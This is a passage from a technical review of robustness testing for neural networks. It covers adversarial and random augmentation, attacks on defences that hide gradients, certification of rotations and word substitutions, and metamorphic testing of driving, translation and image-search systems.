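With 2,500 training images, choosing changes adversarially scored ten points higher than choosing them at random, but with all 50,000 images the gap was 0.3 points. A plausible reason is that a large dataset already contains most of the natural variation the search would find.

The adversarial change to the code was also much smaller than the random one. Yüksel and colleagues limited the adversarial change to a total length of 1, while the random change could alter each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 code by up to 0.25, giving it a typical length of about 10. The adversarial change still helped more, but a different amount of random noise might have narrowed the gap.

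Yüksel and colleagues explain the difference from ordinary adversarial training with a hypothesis from Stutz and colleagues that training on pixel attacks lowers accuracy because the attacks take images outside the set of natural images, while changes within that set should improve it. An earlier method of altering codes, which used a generative network that was only approximately reversible, reached 94.2% accuracy on the full dataset, below simple flips and rotations. Yüksel and colleagues attribute this result to errors the network made when reconstructing images.

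### Whether ordinary augmentation protects against attack

The compute-heavy searches would be unnecessary if random augmentation already made networks robust. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* tested whether it does, using three kinds of augmentation on CIFAR-10. Classical augmentation flipped, cropped and rotated images by up to 2 degrees, and changed their brightness and colour. Mixup blended pairs of images and their labels. The third kind added images made by generative adversarial networks. The researchers varied the share of training images they augmented, then attacked each trained network with gradient-based pixel noise.

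Classical augmentation produced the lowest error on clean images. Mixup also lowered clean error but clearly raised the error under attack. The generated images hardly affected clean error, and networks trained with them were among the least vulnerable to attack. The differences between the methods shrank as the attacks grew stronger, and under 100-step attacks, networks trained with more classical augmentation made more errors.

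To explain the pattern, the researchers sampled 1,000 random points at a fixed distance from each image and counted how often the prediction changed. It changed most often for networks trained with Mixup. This agrees with the flat-boundary model of random noise.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, covers more methods. The researchers note that earlier studies had nearly always tested new augmentations together with classical ones, so they tested the two separately. Used alone, Mixup, CutMix and Manifold Mixup (which blends a network's internal signals) made networks considerably easier to attack than no augmentation did. Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, did slight harm, and images from a diffusion model made little difference. Classical augmentation improved robustness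 by a large margin, both alone and when added to the other methods. Earlier studies may therefore have credited the new methods with gains that came largely from flips, rotations and colour changes.

That improvement holds for very weak attacks. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues chose noise just large enough to reveal differences between the networks, 1/255 per pixel in one test. Kamath and colleagues found that training on rotations weakened robustness to pixel noise, but their rotations went up to 180 degrees, so the two results don't contradict each other. Mild augmentation seems to give a little protection against faint noise, far less than adversarial training provides.

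Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also compared augmented images with the two kinds of training set made by Ilyas and colleagues, one built from fragile features and one from robust features. Mixup and CutMix images most often had their nearest neighbours in the fragile-feature set, and classically augmented images least often. This fits how the methods ranked under attack. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers measured nearness with a third network's features, compressed to 100 numbers.

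These experiments used ordinary training, so they don't show whether augmentation helps a network that also trains on adversarial noise. Rebuffi and colleagues studied that combination in *Fixing data augmentation to improve adversarial robustness* (2021). According to Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues' summary table of earlier work, Cutout and generated images improved robustness in that setting, CutMix made no difference and Mixup reduced it. However, the introduction to the same paper lists all of these methods as improvements. The discrepancy may come from weight averaging, which keeps a running average of a network's parameters during training. Rebuffi and colleagues reported that augmentation could greatly improve adversarial training when combined with weight averaging, so the same method can have opposite effects with and without it.

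### Retraining on altered text

For text, retraining has worked best on failures with a simple, known cause. Ribeiro and colleagues applied their replacement rules to training examples, kept the labels and retrained the models. This removed most of the errors the rules had caused and largely preserved accuracy. But each rule repairs one known failure, so the result is little evidence of how the models handle rewordings that no rule covers.

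Retraining has worked less well against word-replacement attacks. After Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on sentences altered by TextFooler, a new attack had to change more words and succeeded less often, but it still fooled BERT on most film reviews.

Wrong labels may be part of the reason. Suppose someone added 1,000 TextFooler sentences that had passed AdvGLUE's automatic filters to a training set, with their original labels. Going by the workers' verdicts on sentiment, about 210 of those labels would be wrong and 420 doubtful. For 1,000 sentences with TextBugger's typing errors, about 40 would be wrong and 180 doubtful. The share of wrong labels may be lower in unfiltered output, but typing errors look like much safer training material than word replacements.

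### Unequal effects on different classes

An average can also improve while results on some inputs get worse. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025), Amerehi and Healy fine-tuned an ImageNet network on images with noise of up to 0.03 per pixel and compared errors across the 1,000 classes. They also tried giving the network extra outputs for the operations used to alter images, so the label for an altered image of a dog might put 97% on "dog" and 3% on the operation.

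| Training | Clean error | Error on ImageNet-C | Error under attack | Spread of clean error across classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.9% | 58.1% | 94.1% | 15.7 |
| Adversarial | 32.2% | 71.4% | 70.3% | 17.8 |
| Adversarial, with operation labels | 26.7% | 66.4% | 32.7% | 16.8 |

The spread is a standard deviation in percentage points. Ordinary adversarial training made the network more robust to the noise it was trained on, but lowered its accuracy by 11 points on clean photographs and 13 on corruptions it wasn't trained on. Accuracy also fell more for some classes than others. A class one standard deviation worse than average had an error of about 37% before adversarial training and 50% after it.

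Under attack, the ordinary network failed on nearly everything, so its error varied least across classes, with a spread of 4.7 points. Adversarial training raised that spread to 15.8 points because some classes gained much more protection than others. An average error of 70% does not show this difference.

Random augmentation can have similar side effects. Amerehi and Healy cite findings that random cropping improves average accuracy but makes accuracy much worse on certain classes, and that random colour changes make networks more robust to colour and brightness but less robust to pose.

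The variant with operation labels lowered all the error rates in the table, although clean and corruption errors remained above those of the ordinary network. The attack added only 6 points to its clean error, compared with 38 points for standard adversarial training, which is surprising because the main difference between the two methods is a small change to the labels. That change may have made the gradient less useful to the attack without removing the inputs that fool the network. Amerehi and Healy used only one kind of attack, a 40-step gradient search similar to the one in training, so the network's worst-case error is at least 32.7%.

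## What failed searches and certificates show

One flipped prediction proves that a model fails under some allowed transformation. A search that finds no flip proves much less, because it may have missed a transformation that causes one. As Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, an attacker needs only one way to succeed, while a defender has to show that no attack can. A certificate is meant to prove that no allowed transformation flips the prediction.

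### The limits of random testing

Suppose a tester draws 300 random rotations of one photograph from the allowed range, and the classifier gets them all right. If it failed on 1% of the allowed rotations, the chance of 300 correct answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, after n random tries without a failure, the tester can say with the same confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n.

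A random search that finds no failures limits how often the classifier is likely to fail on rotated inputs, but it doesn't rule out failures. Suppose the allowed range is 30 degrees either way and the classifier fails only between 14.0 and 14.3 degrees. The failure rate is then 0.5%, and 300 random tries miss the band 22% of the time. They miss a band 0.05 degrees wide 78% of the time. Adding horizontal and vertical shifts can make failures even harder to find. If the failure region spans a tenth of the allowed range for the rotation and for each shift, it fills only a thousandth of the search space, and 300 tries miss it 74% of the time.

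The confidence level also applies to only one photograph at a time. If 1,000 photographs each had a failure rate of 1%, about 49 of them would produce no errors in 300 tries. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% for all 1,000 at once, the tester would need nearly 1,000 tries per photograph.

Even this calculation isn't possible for a gradient search, because its tries aren't random draws. When the search finds no errors, the main reason to think the model is robust is that the same search has found errors in other models. That reason no longer holds if something about this model stops the search from working.

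### Defences that stopped the search from working

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences against pixel noise that a leading machine learning conference had accepted for 2018. The defences' designers claimed, without proof, that they worked even against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the nine appeared robust because their gradients were missing, wrong or random. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

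One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.71 changes the row, but raising it to 0.69 does not, so the loss has no slope there for a search to follow. Athalye and colleagues computed the network's output as usual but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel (about 8/255), their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack.

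Combining the encoding with adversarial training had seemed to give 80% accuracy. Under the new attack, accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The network had trained on changes found by a weak search, and it often failed on those found by a stronger one.

Another defence randomly augmented each ImageNet image before classifying it, by resizing it to a width between 299 and 330 pixels and padding it to 331. A change that fools the network at one size may fail at another, and the designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy only to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random resizings and reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

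They list five signs that a gradient search isn't working properly:

- A single gradient step does more damage than many small ones.
- Attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with it.
- Unlimited noise doesn't bring accuracy down to zero.
- Random tries find errors that the gradient search misses.
- Allowing much more noise doesn't produce many more errors.

The fourth sign alone doesn't prove that a defence hides its gradients, since it also appeared in Engstrom and colleagues' rotation tests of undefended networks. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, although some defences hide their gradients without showing them. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

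### Attack ensembles

Since any single search can fail, Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and keeping the most harmful result for each image. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools images 21 to 50. Accuracy is 70% under each attack alone, but 50% when an image must withstand both.

AutoAttack, a standard package of this kind, runs four attacks in a fixed sequence. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, relies on it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticise AutoAttack for testing a single noise limit and for giving no indication of how much a better search might find. They instead use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, so one run gives accuracy at every limit. For example, if the smallest changes found for five images have sizes 1, 2, 2,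 5 and 9, accuracy is 40% at a limit of 4 and 20% at a limit of 8.

To build an ensemble, Scionis and colleagues' program starts with no attacks and a fixed budget of passes through the network. It repeatedly gives part of the budget to whichever attack brings the largest improvement per pass. They compare the ensemble's result on each image with the smallest change that any attack in a large pool found. An ensemble that always matches this scores 100%. They chose the ensembles using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others.

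With 12,000 passes per image, the new ensemble for noise with a cap on each pixel matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models, but never by as much as one percentage point on this score. AutoAttack was therefore already a strong search for this kind of noise, which is the most commonly tested. When the limit applied to the total length of the change, the new ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 models, by up to 4.75 points. The choice of limit matters more for rankings. When the researchers varied the limit on total length, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places.

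Even a score of 100% shows only that no other attack in the pool did better, and only for pixel noise.

### Interval bounds for word substitutions

A certificate covers every transformation in the set, including those that nobody tried. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right and for which the proof succeeds. If the proof fails, the model may still be robust on that example, because the method may have been too crude to show it. With a valid proof for every certified example,

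certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under any search.

The simplest method uses intervals. Suppose a sentiment classifier adds up one number per word and calls a review positive if the total is above 0. In the sentence about Atlantis, the tester allows "wonderful" (2.6) or "terrific" (2.2) in place of "fantastic" (3.0), and "buried" (−0.5) in place of "hidden" (−0.2). The other words add 0.1. The lowest possible total is 2.2 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.8, so the classifier calls all six versions of the sentence positive.

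That one calculation replaces six runs of the classifier. A review with 20 replaceable words and five choices for each has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions, but the calculation is only slightly longer. For a neural network, a program passes the lowest and highest possible value of every number through each layer, which takes roughly twice as much computation as classifying one text. Jia and colleagues (2019) used these interval bounds to certify text classifiers against sets of word substitutions.

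The guarantee covers every combination of words on the lists and assumes that each combination keeps the label. The human studies showed that this is a strong assumption for word replacement.

Interval arithmetic also doesn't record how numbers depend on one another. Suppose two units in a network always output the same value, somewhere between 2.2 and 3.0, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.8 to 0.8. Over many layers these errors build up, and the final range can become too wide to prove anything.

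### Straight-line bounds for rotations

Rotation makes this problem worse because one angle controls all the pixels. If each pixel can vary independently within an interval, the set includes a huge number of images that no rotation can produce, and the network may fail on some of them. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepG, a system that instead bounds each pixel's value between two linear functions of the angle.

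Their worked example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit as the angle φ goes from 0 to 45 degrees, or 0.79 radians. The program first samples five angles:

| Angle φ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

It then finds the line that fits these points most closely without rising above any of them, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ. This line is not yet a valid lower bound, because it gives 1.07 at an angle of 0 and no pixel can exceed 1.

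The second step limits how far the line can rise above the true value between the samples. The program calculates an upper limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change. If the gap is 0.05 in the middle of an interval 0.4 degrees wide and can change by at most 0.1 per degree, it is at least 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03 throughout the interval. Splitting the range into smaller intervals makes the estimate more accurate. For the example pixel, the program finds that the line rises above the true value by 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02, so it lowers the whole line by their sum, 0.10. The new line, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is a valid bound at every angle in the range.

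The same procedure gives an upper line. A second program carries the lines for all the pixels through the network and checks whether the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class. If so, no angle in the range can change the prediction. The proof is deterministic, but it assumes a particular way of computing the rotated image, usually a weighted average of neighbouring pixels.

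DeepG is slow, so Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, developed Super-DeepG, which replaces the step-by-step optimisation with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all the pixels at once. The table gives their measurements on networks that came with DeepG, using the fastest reported settings for Super-DeepG. Both methods split the rotation range into pieces and prove robustness on each piece separately.

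| Images and rotations | Correct when upright | Certified | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, up to 30 degrees, in pieces of 6 degrees | 98% | 86% | 48 | 0.13 |
| MNIST, up to 30 degrees, in pieces of 1 degree | 98% | 98% | 211 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10 degrees, in pieces of 1 degree | 74% | 65% | 2,390 | 1.90 |

With pieces of 1 degree, the proof succeeded for every MNIST digit that the network classified correctly. On CIFAR-10 it left 9 of the 100 test images undecided, so worst-case accuracy on the 100 images is between 65% and 74%. The 65% figure has a standard error of about 5 points as an estimate for CIFAR-10 in general. Some of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

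Tighter bounds can make up for wide pieces. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces the single lines with bounds made of several straight segments. Cohen and colleagues report that this certified 91% of the MNIST digits with 6-degree pieces, at 28 seconds per image. Their own method outperforms it by using smaller pieces.

Plain intervals do much worse on an ordinary network. FGV, a very fast interval method, certified only 23% of the CIFAR-10 images, even with pieces only two millionths of a degree wide. On a network trained for FGV, both methods certified 63%, so loose bounds can be good enough if the network is trained to suit them.

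Cohen and colleagues also tried a larger task, using TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On a network with no special training for rotation, they certified 18% of the images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, at 3.7 seconds each. FGV certified 10% before it ran out of memory, and the original DeepG doesn't scale to this task. They eventually aim to certify systems that detect runways for landing aircraft, which will require extending the method from classifying images to locating objects.

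### Smoothing over random transformations

To defend against rotations, Engstrom and colleagues ran the original classifier on randomly altered copies of an input and used its most common answer. Smoothing uses the same kind of vote and adds a proof of robustness. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) calculate how large a transformation the vote can withstand.

Brightness changes are a simple case. An attacker adds an amount b to every pixel, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. The program then adds a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The two amounts add up, so an attack of b = 0.15 only moves the mean of the total from 0 to 0.15.

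Suppose the original classifier answers "cat" for 90% of the random versions of an unaltered photograph. The worst case is that all its errors lie at one end, say among the brightest 10%. In a normal distribution, these begin 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, at 0.256. An attack of 0.15 moves more of the random versions past that point, but "cat" still wins with 70%. Its share falls to 50% only when the attack reaches 0.256, so no smaller change can alter the vote. The general condition is

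|b| < (τ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where τ is the standard deviation of the random brightness, p₁ is a lower bound on the winning class's share, p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The program has to estimate the shares by sampling. If it draws 300 random versions and the classifier answers "cat" for all of them, the share is above 99% with 95% confidence. By the formula, brightness changes of up to about 0.46 then can't flip the vote, at the same confidence. The 300 tries are enough because a vote over a wide range of brightness can't change abruptly. The guarantee applies only to the vote, and the original classifier may still fail at some particular brightness even after 300 tries without a failure. The guarantee also assumes that brightness changes add up, which stops being true if software cuts off values above pure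 white.

Rotations don't add up in this way. Rotating a picture by 15 degrees twice gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30, because each rotation has to recompute pixels between grid points. Li and colleagues therefore smooth with pixel noise and cover the range of angles in three steps:

1. They rotate the picture to many sampled angles and calculate how much further pixel change the vote withstands at each.
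2. They prove an upper limit on how far, in pixel distance, any rotation in the range can be from the nearest sampled one.
3. If that limit is below the smallest change from the first step, the vote is the same at every angle.

This gave a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30 degrees. That figure isn't comparable with the 31.42% that Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary network scored under grid search, because the certified figure is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy and the grid figure is an upper limit. The grid also included shifts.

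The main drawback is the number of times the network has to run. With 1,000 sampled angles and 1,000 noisy copies at each, certifying one photograph would take a million runs. Li and colleagues reduce this number by sampling progressively, but even an ordinary prediction takes many runs, because the classifier's answer is a vote over their results.

### Voting without a proof

Many defences classify altered copies of an input and take a vote, without proving anything about the result. Brignac, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification*, did this for radar images of ground vehicles. A generative model redraws each image as if the radar had viewed the vehicle from other angles, and the final label is a vote over a classifier's predictions for the new views. With ten views, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 90.0% to 94.7%.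 Under the strongest iterative pixel attack they tried, it rose from 0% to 94.2%.

These figures measure how well the vote resists particular attacks. In TSS, a proof limits how much an attack of a given size can change the vote. Here the generative model receives the attacked image, and no one has shown how much a small change in that image can alter the generated views. An attacker who knew about the generative model could look for changes that persist in those views. Brignac and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

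Earlier defences give reason for caution. PixelDefend, one of the defences Athalye and colleagues examined, used a generative model to clean images before classifying them. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, but an attack that took the cleaning into account lowered it to 9%. The radar defence may hold up better because it draws a vehicle from new angles instead of cleaning up the same view, but only an attack that takes the redrawing into account can show whether it does.

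### The edge of the transformation set

These certificates cover only the transformations in their set. A proof for rotations of up to 10 degrees doesn't cover 11 degrees, or a rotation of 5 degrees combined with a shift. Engstrom and colleagues' tests on MNIST showed that this combination matters in practice. A certificate for word substitutions doesn't cover a typing error or a word missing from the lists.

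DeepG can handle several transformations together, but it needs a proof for every combination of the pieces into which their ranges are split. Rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction take 60 pieces of 1 degree each. Adding two shifts, with ten pieces each, would require 6,000 proofs per image.

How software fills the empty corners of a rotated image also matters, as it did in Engstrom and colleagues' training experiments. Cohen and colleagues' formula treats everything outside the original frame as black, so their proofs apply to images with black corners. The proofs don't cover photos from a tilted camera, which records new scenery in the corners.

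## Tests of working software

Testers usually compare a program's output with the correct output. This is impractical for a network that steers a car, because someone would have to work out the correct steering angle for every altered picture of a road. Metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu described in 1998, checks a relation between two outputs instead. A program that adds two numbers should give the same result for 3 and 5 as for 5 and 3, so a tester can detect an error without knowing the sum.

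For a classifier and a label-preserving transformation, the relation is f(t(x)) = f(x), which is the label-free test from the first section and the basis of CheckList's invariance tests. A steering network outputs a number that nearly always changes a little, so the tester has to set a tolerance:

|f(t(x)) − f(x)| ≤ tolerance.

Suppose the network steers 4 degrees to the left on a dry road, and the tester then adds rain to the picture. With a tolerance of 2 degrees, the network passes if it now steers 5 degrees to the left and fails if it steers 12 degrees to the right. A tighter tolerance catches more real errors but also produces more false alarms.

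### Networks that check one another

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) avoided the need for labels by giving the same image to several networks built for the same task. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one must be wrong. Comparing different programs on the same input is called differential testing. Metamorphic testing instead compares one program's outputs on related inputs.

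The search starts from an image on which all the networks agree and picks one network at random as its target. Suppose networks A, B and C all label a picture "car" and the target is A. The program follows the gradient to change the picture so as to raise

P_B(car) + P_C(car) − λP_A(car),

where P is the probability that each network gives to "car" and λ sets how hard the search pushes against A. It stops when A's answer differs from the others'. The changes had to resemble something that can happen to a camera: brighter or darker light, a rectangle blocking part of the lens, or small black spots of dirt.

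In their main driving tests, Pei and colleagues changed only the lighting in road images. They tested three networks based on DAVE-2, a steering system from Nvidia. They started each run from 2,000 random images and found 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 images that made the networks disagree. In one example, a network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

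All three networks had scored above 99.9% on ordinary test images. That score was 1 minus the mean squared steering error, on a scale where the sharpest turn is 1. A network wrong by 0.1 on every image would still score 99%.

The search counts disagreements between the networks, which may not match the number of errors. When two networks differ, the test alone doesn't show which is wrong. It also misses any error that all three make, and they may well share some because Pei and colleagues trained them on the same driving data.

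The method also worked on networks that detect malicious Android apps. To keep the apps working, the search could only add entries to an app's manifest, a file that lists details such as the permissions the app requests. For each of the 2,000 starting apps, the search found a change that made the networks disagree.

Pei and colleagues wanted the search to find varied failures. Software testers measure how thorough a test is by code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the test runs. Similarly, neuron coverage is the share of a network's units whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Ten random inputs ran every line of code in each tested network but activated at most 34% of its units. Rewarding the search for activating new units made its altered digits more varied, but the search found fewer disagreements (776 instead of 871 in one run).

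### Rain, fog and steering angles

*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2017) applied metamorphic testing to three networks that placed second, third and sixth in a public self-driving contest run by Udacity, an online school. The researchers changed the brightness and contrast of the input pictures; shifted, resized, slanted, rotated and blurred them; and added rain and fog with Photoshop filters.

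Their basic relation was that the steering angle should stay the same. To reduce false alarms, they replaced it with

(human angle − network's angle on the altered image)² ≤ λ × (network's mean squared error on unaltered images).

This test needs labels because it compares the network's angle with the one a human driver chose on the original road. It follows the corrupted-instance definition from the first section. The main results use λ = 5, which permits large errors. Angles in the contest data are fractions of 25 degrees, the sharpest turn the car could make. A network with a mean squared error of 0.06 can therefore differ from the human by up to √(5 × 0.06) = 0.55, or about 14 degrees.

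The table gives the number of failures the tool reported for each network. The total also includes failures from simple changes and combinations of changes that the program chose to raise neuron coverage. The tolerances follow from the formula and each network's error on unaltered images.

| Network | Place in contest | Tolerance | Rain | Fog | All changes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
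| Rambo | 2nd | 12.5 degrees | 27 | 4,112 | 4,854 | 90 |
| Chauffeur | 3rd | 14 degrees | 650 | 201 | 1,092 | 26 |
| Epoch | 6th | 18 degrees | 64 | 135 | 393 | 14 |

The network that placed lowest in the contest had the fewest reported failures, partly because the formula gives a wider tolerance to networks that steer less accurately on ordinary images. A fixed tolerance would have made the comparison between networks fairer.

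The totals also depend heavily on λ. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced reported failures from 9,018 to 2,801 in fog and from 6,133 to 63 in rain. At λ = 5, Rambo's failures in fog make up 65% of the 6,339 reports, so the total is weak evidence about the other networks or other kinds of change.

Tian and colleagues reviewed the reports and judged 130 of them, or 2%, to be false alarms. The rate was 8% for simple changes such as shifts and under 1% for fog. The researchers were assessing their own tool, and they describe their judgements as subjective and approximate.

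Tian and colleagues had also removed some likely false alarms beforehand. If a simple change, such as a rotation by a certain angle, altered a network's average error by more than a set amount, they left it out, because the correct steering angle might have changed too, as it can with a large rotation. But a change that causes real mistakes on most images also raises the average error, so this filter can hide the worst failures. Fog raised Epoch's error from 0.10 to 0.18, which is more than the 0.03 increase allowed for simple changes, and it counted only because they exempted weather from the filter. Retraining on foggy and rainy images brought the error back to 0.10.

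They also used neuron coverage to guide their search, reasoning that it varies with the network's behavior. But the correlation between coverage and steering angle was 0.78 for Epoch and only about −0.1 for the other two networks, so high neuron coverage is weak evidence that a driving test has been thorough.

### Commercial translation services

Translation is harder to check because a sentence can have many correct translations. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) instead compares the grammatical structure of translations. If two English sentences differ in only one noun or adjective, their translations should usually have the same structure.

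In one example, Google Translate correctly put "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese. When the researchers replaced "smart" with "tall", the Chinese sentence meant "I live on campus, I am tall". Their method works in four steps:

1. BERT proposes replacements for one word that fit the rest of the sentence.
2. The service translates the original and all the altered sentences.
3. A parser lists the grammatical links in each translation, such as those between a verb and its subject.
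4. The program counts how many links of each type each translation has, adds up the differences from the original's translation, and reports the sentence if the total exceeds a threshold.

If the first translation has one subject link and two modifier links, and the second has two subject links and one modifier link, the distance is 1 + 1 = 2.

He and colleagues tested Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator by having them translate 200 English sentences from news articles into Chinese. They then read the reported translations themselves.

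| Service | Sentences reported | Confirmed to contain an error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 92 | 64 (69.5%) | 28 |
| Bing Microsoft Translator | 100 | 70 (70%) | 30 |

About three reports in ten were therefore false alarms, far more than in the driving tests. Comparing the translations letter by letter instead of by structure was less precise, with 55% of reports confirmed for Google and 59% for Bing. The most common errors were mistranslated words, missing words and muddled logic. In one sentence, "lying to Congress", which is a crime, became just "lying".

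The error in a confirmed report was often there before a word was changed. A report counted as correct if the translation of either the original sentence or the most deviant altered one was faulty. Of the 100 distinct errors the researchers found in Google's translations, 55 were in translations of original sentences and 45 appeared only after the change.

These word changes also don't preserve the label. Replacing "smart" with "tall" changes the meaning, so the correct translation changes too, and only its structure should stay the same. Metamorphic testing is broader than the search for adversarial augmentations because it works with any relation a tester can predict.

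Other researchers have tried different relations. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) credits Pesu and colleagues with the first metamorphic test of translation. It also describes TransRepair, which makes small changes to a sentence, looks for inconsistencies between the translations, and tries to repair them automatically.

### Image search

An image search system converts each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the stored pictures whose embeddings are closest to the query's. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*, De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied which changes to a picture best expose errors in such systems.

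They collected 50 techniques from 56 papers, nearly all published since 2020, and sorted them into ten groups. Four groups cover geometric changes, changes of light and colour, noise, and filters such as blur. Another covers cropping, erasing or rearranging parts of a picture. Two more cover mixing a picture with itself or with others, two cover different kinds of generative model, and the last covers adversarial pixel noise.

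They applied nearly all of these to Amazon Titan, a commercial embedding service, and to the open model OpenCLIP. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and March Networks, the company that funded the work. The relation required a search with an altered picture to return only pictures from the original's category. In a search with a foggy photograph of a dog, for example, every cat in the results counts as a failure.

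The table gives the odds of a wrong result for some of the changes, relative to a search among unaltered pictures. Each figure is an average over the two models and three collections.

| Change | Average odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Repainting the picture in another style | 0.82 |
| Adding fog, rain, snow or frost | 0.79 |
| Dimension reduction (compressing the picture's features into fewer numbers) | 0.78 |
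| Cutting the picture into patches and shuffling them | 0.77 |
| Pixel noise from the fast gradient sign method | 0.64 |
| Horizontal or vertical flip | 0.55 |
| Brightness | 0.49 |

A ratio below 1 here mainly reflects the set-up, though it would normally mean that a change made errors less likely. Each search of the altered collection returned twice as many pictures as a search of the original one, because the database held the altered copies as well as the originals. De Silva and colleagues therefore use the ratios only to rank the changes. They also describe using the original photographs as the queries. If so, the scores measure how well the systems keep altered copies together with their category, and are weaker evidence of how the systems respond to a foggy query.

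Shuffled and repainted pictures caused many failures but looked very unnatural. De Silva and colleagues had the vision-language model LLaVA score each picture's realism on nine criteria, such as lighting and the edges of objects. Rewording LLaVA's instructions moved the average score by 2.8 points out of 18, so the researchers relied only on the ranking. They recommend weather effects and dimension reduction, which caused many failures and looked more natural.

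The weather result may partly come from changed labels. On CIFAR-10's small images, adding weather lowered the average similarity between the old and new embeddings to 0.288, where identical embeddings score 1. De Silva and colleagues acknowledge that a different search result may be correct if the change has effectively made a different picture, so they treat such failure counts as upper limits. They also tested each change at only one strength, so milder weather or a stronger blur could change the ranking.

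The distance a change moved the embedding had almost no correlation with failures across the techniques (−0.03). Adversarial noise moved OpenCLIP's embeddings less than Titan's but caused more failures in OpenCLIP. This fits the linear explanation of adversarial examples, in which the direction of a change matters more than its size.

### Test failures and failures in use

Tian and colleagues cite real accidents as a reason for their tests. One car crashed in the rain during a competition in 2014, and in 2016 a Tesla on autopilot crashed, killing its driver, after failing to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. Rain and contrast are among the changes *DeepTest* makes to its images. But Tian and colleagues tested networks from a contest, not the software in those cars, so their results don't show whether the tests would have predicted either crash. In a third accident on their list,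 a Google car hit a bus because it wrongly predicted that the bus would give way, a mistake that adding rain or fog to a picture would not have exposed.

The contest networks also never steered a car in these tests. They processed recorded images, which their output could not change, whereas in a moving car each steering angle affects the next image. If the camera takes 20 images a second, a single wrong angle lasts a twentieth of a second, and the network may correct it straight away. But a series of errors too small to count as failures in the test could gradually take the car out of its lane. The number of failed images could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

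He and colleagues tested services that people rely on, so their results are closer to failures in use. They describe a father who used Google Translate to read the Zurich zoo's rules in German. The translation left out that free entry for children up to 15 applied only on their birthday, and the zoo refused to let his son in free. The researchers' test found many errors like this, with words missing from the translation. After they published the errors, some disappeared from the services. These results show that the test can find errors that matter to users, but not how often users encounter them.

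None of these four studies measured whether the systems with more test failures also fail more often in use. In the driving tests, Rambo had about 30 times as many reported failures in simulated fog as Epoch, so it should steer much worse than Epoch in real fog if the simulation is a good guide. Recordings from real fog, with a human driver's steering angles, would be enough for a first check. A more complete check would let both networks steer on a closed track.

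### The legal requirement in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from their operating environment. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which the article also calls adversarial examples.

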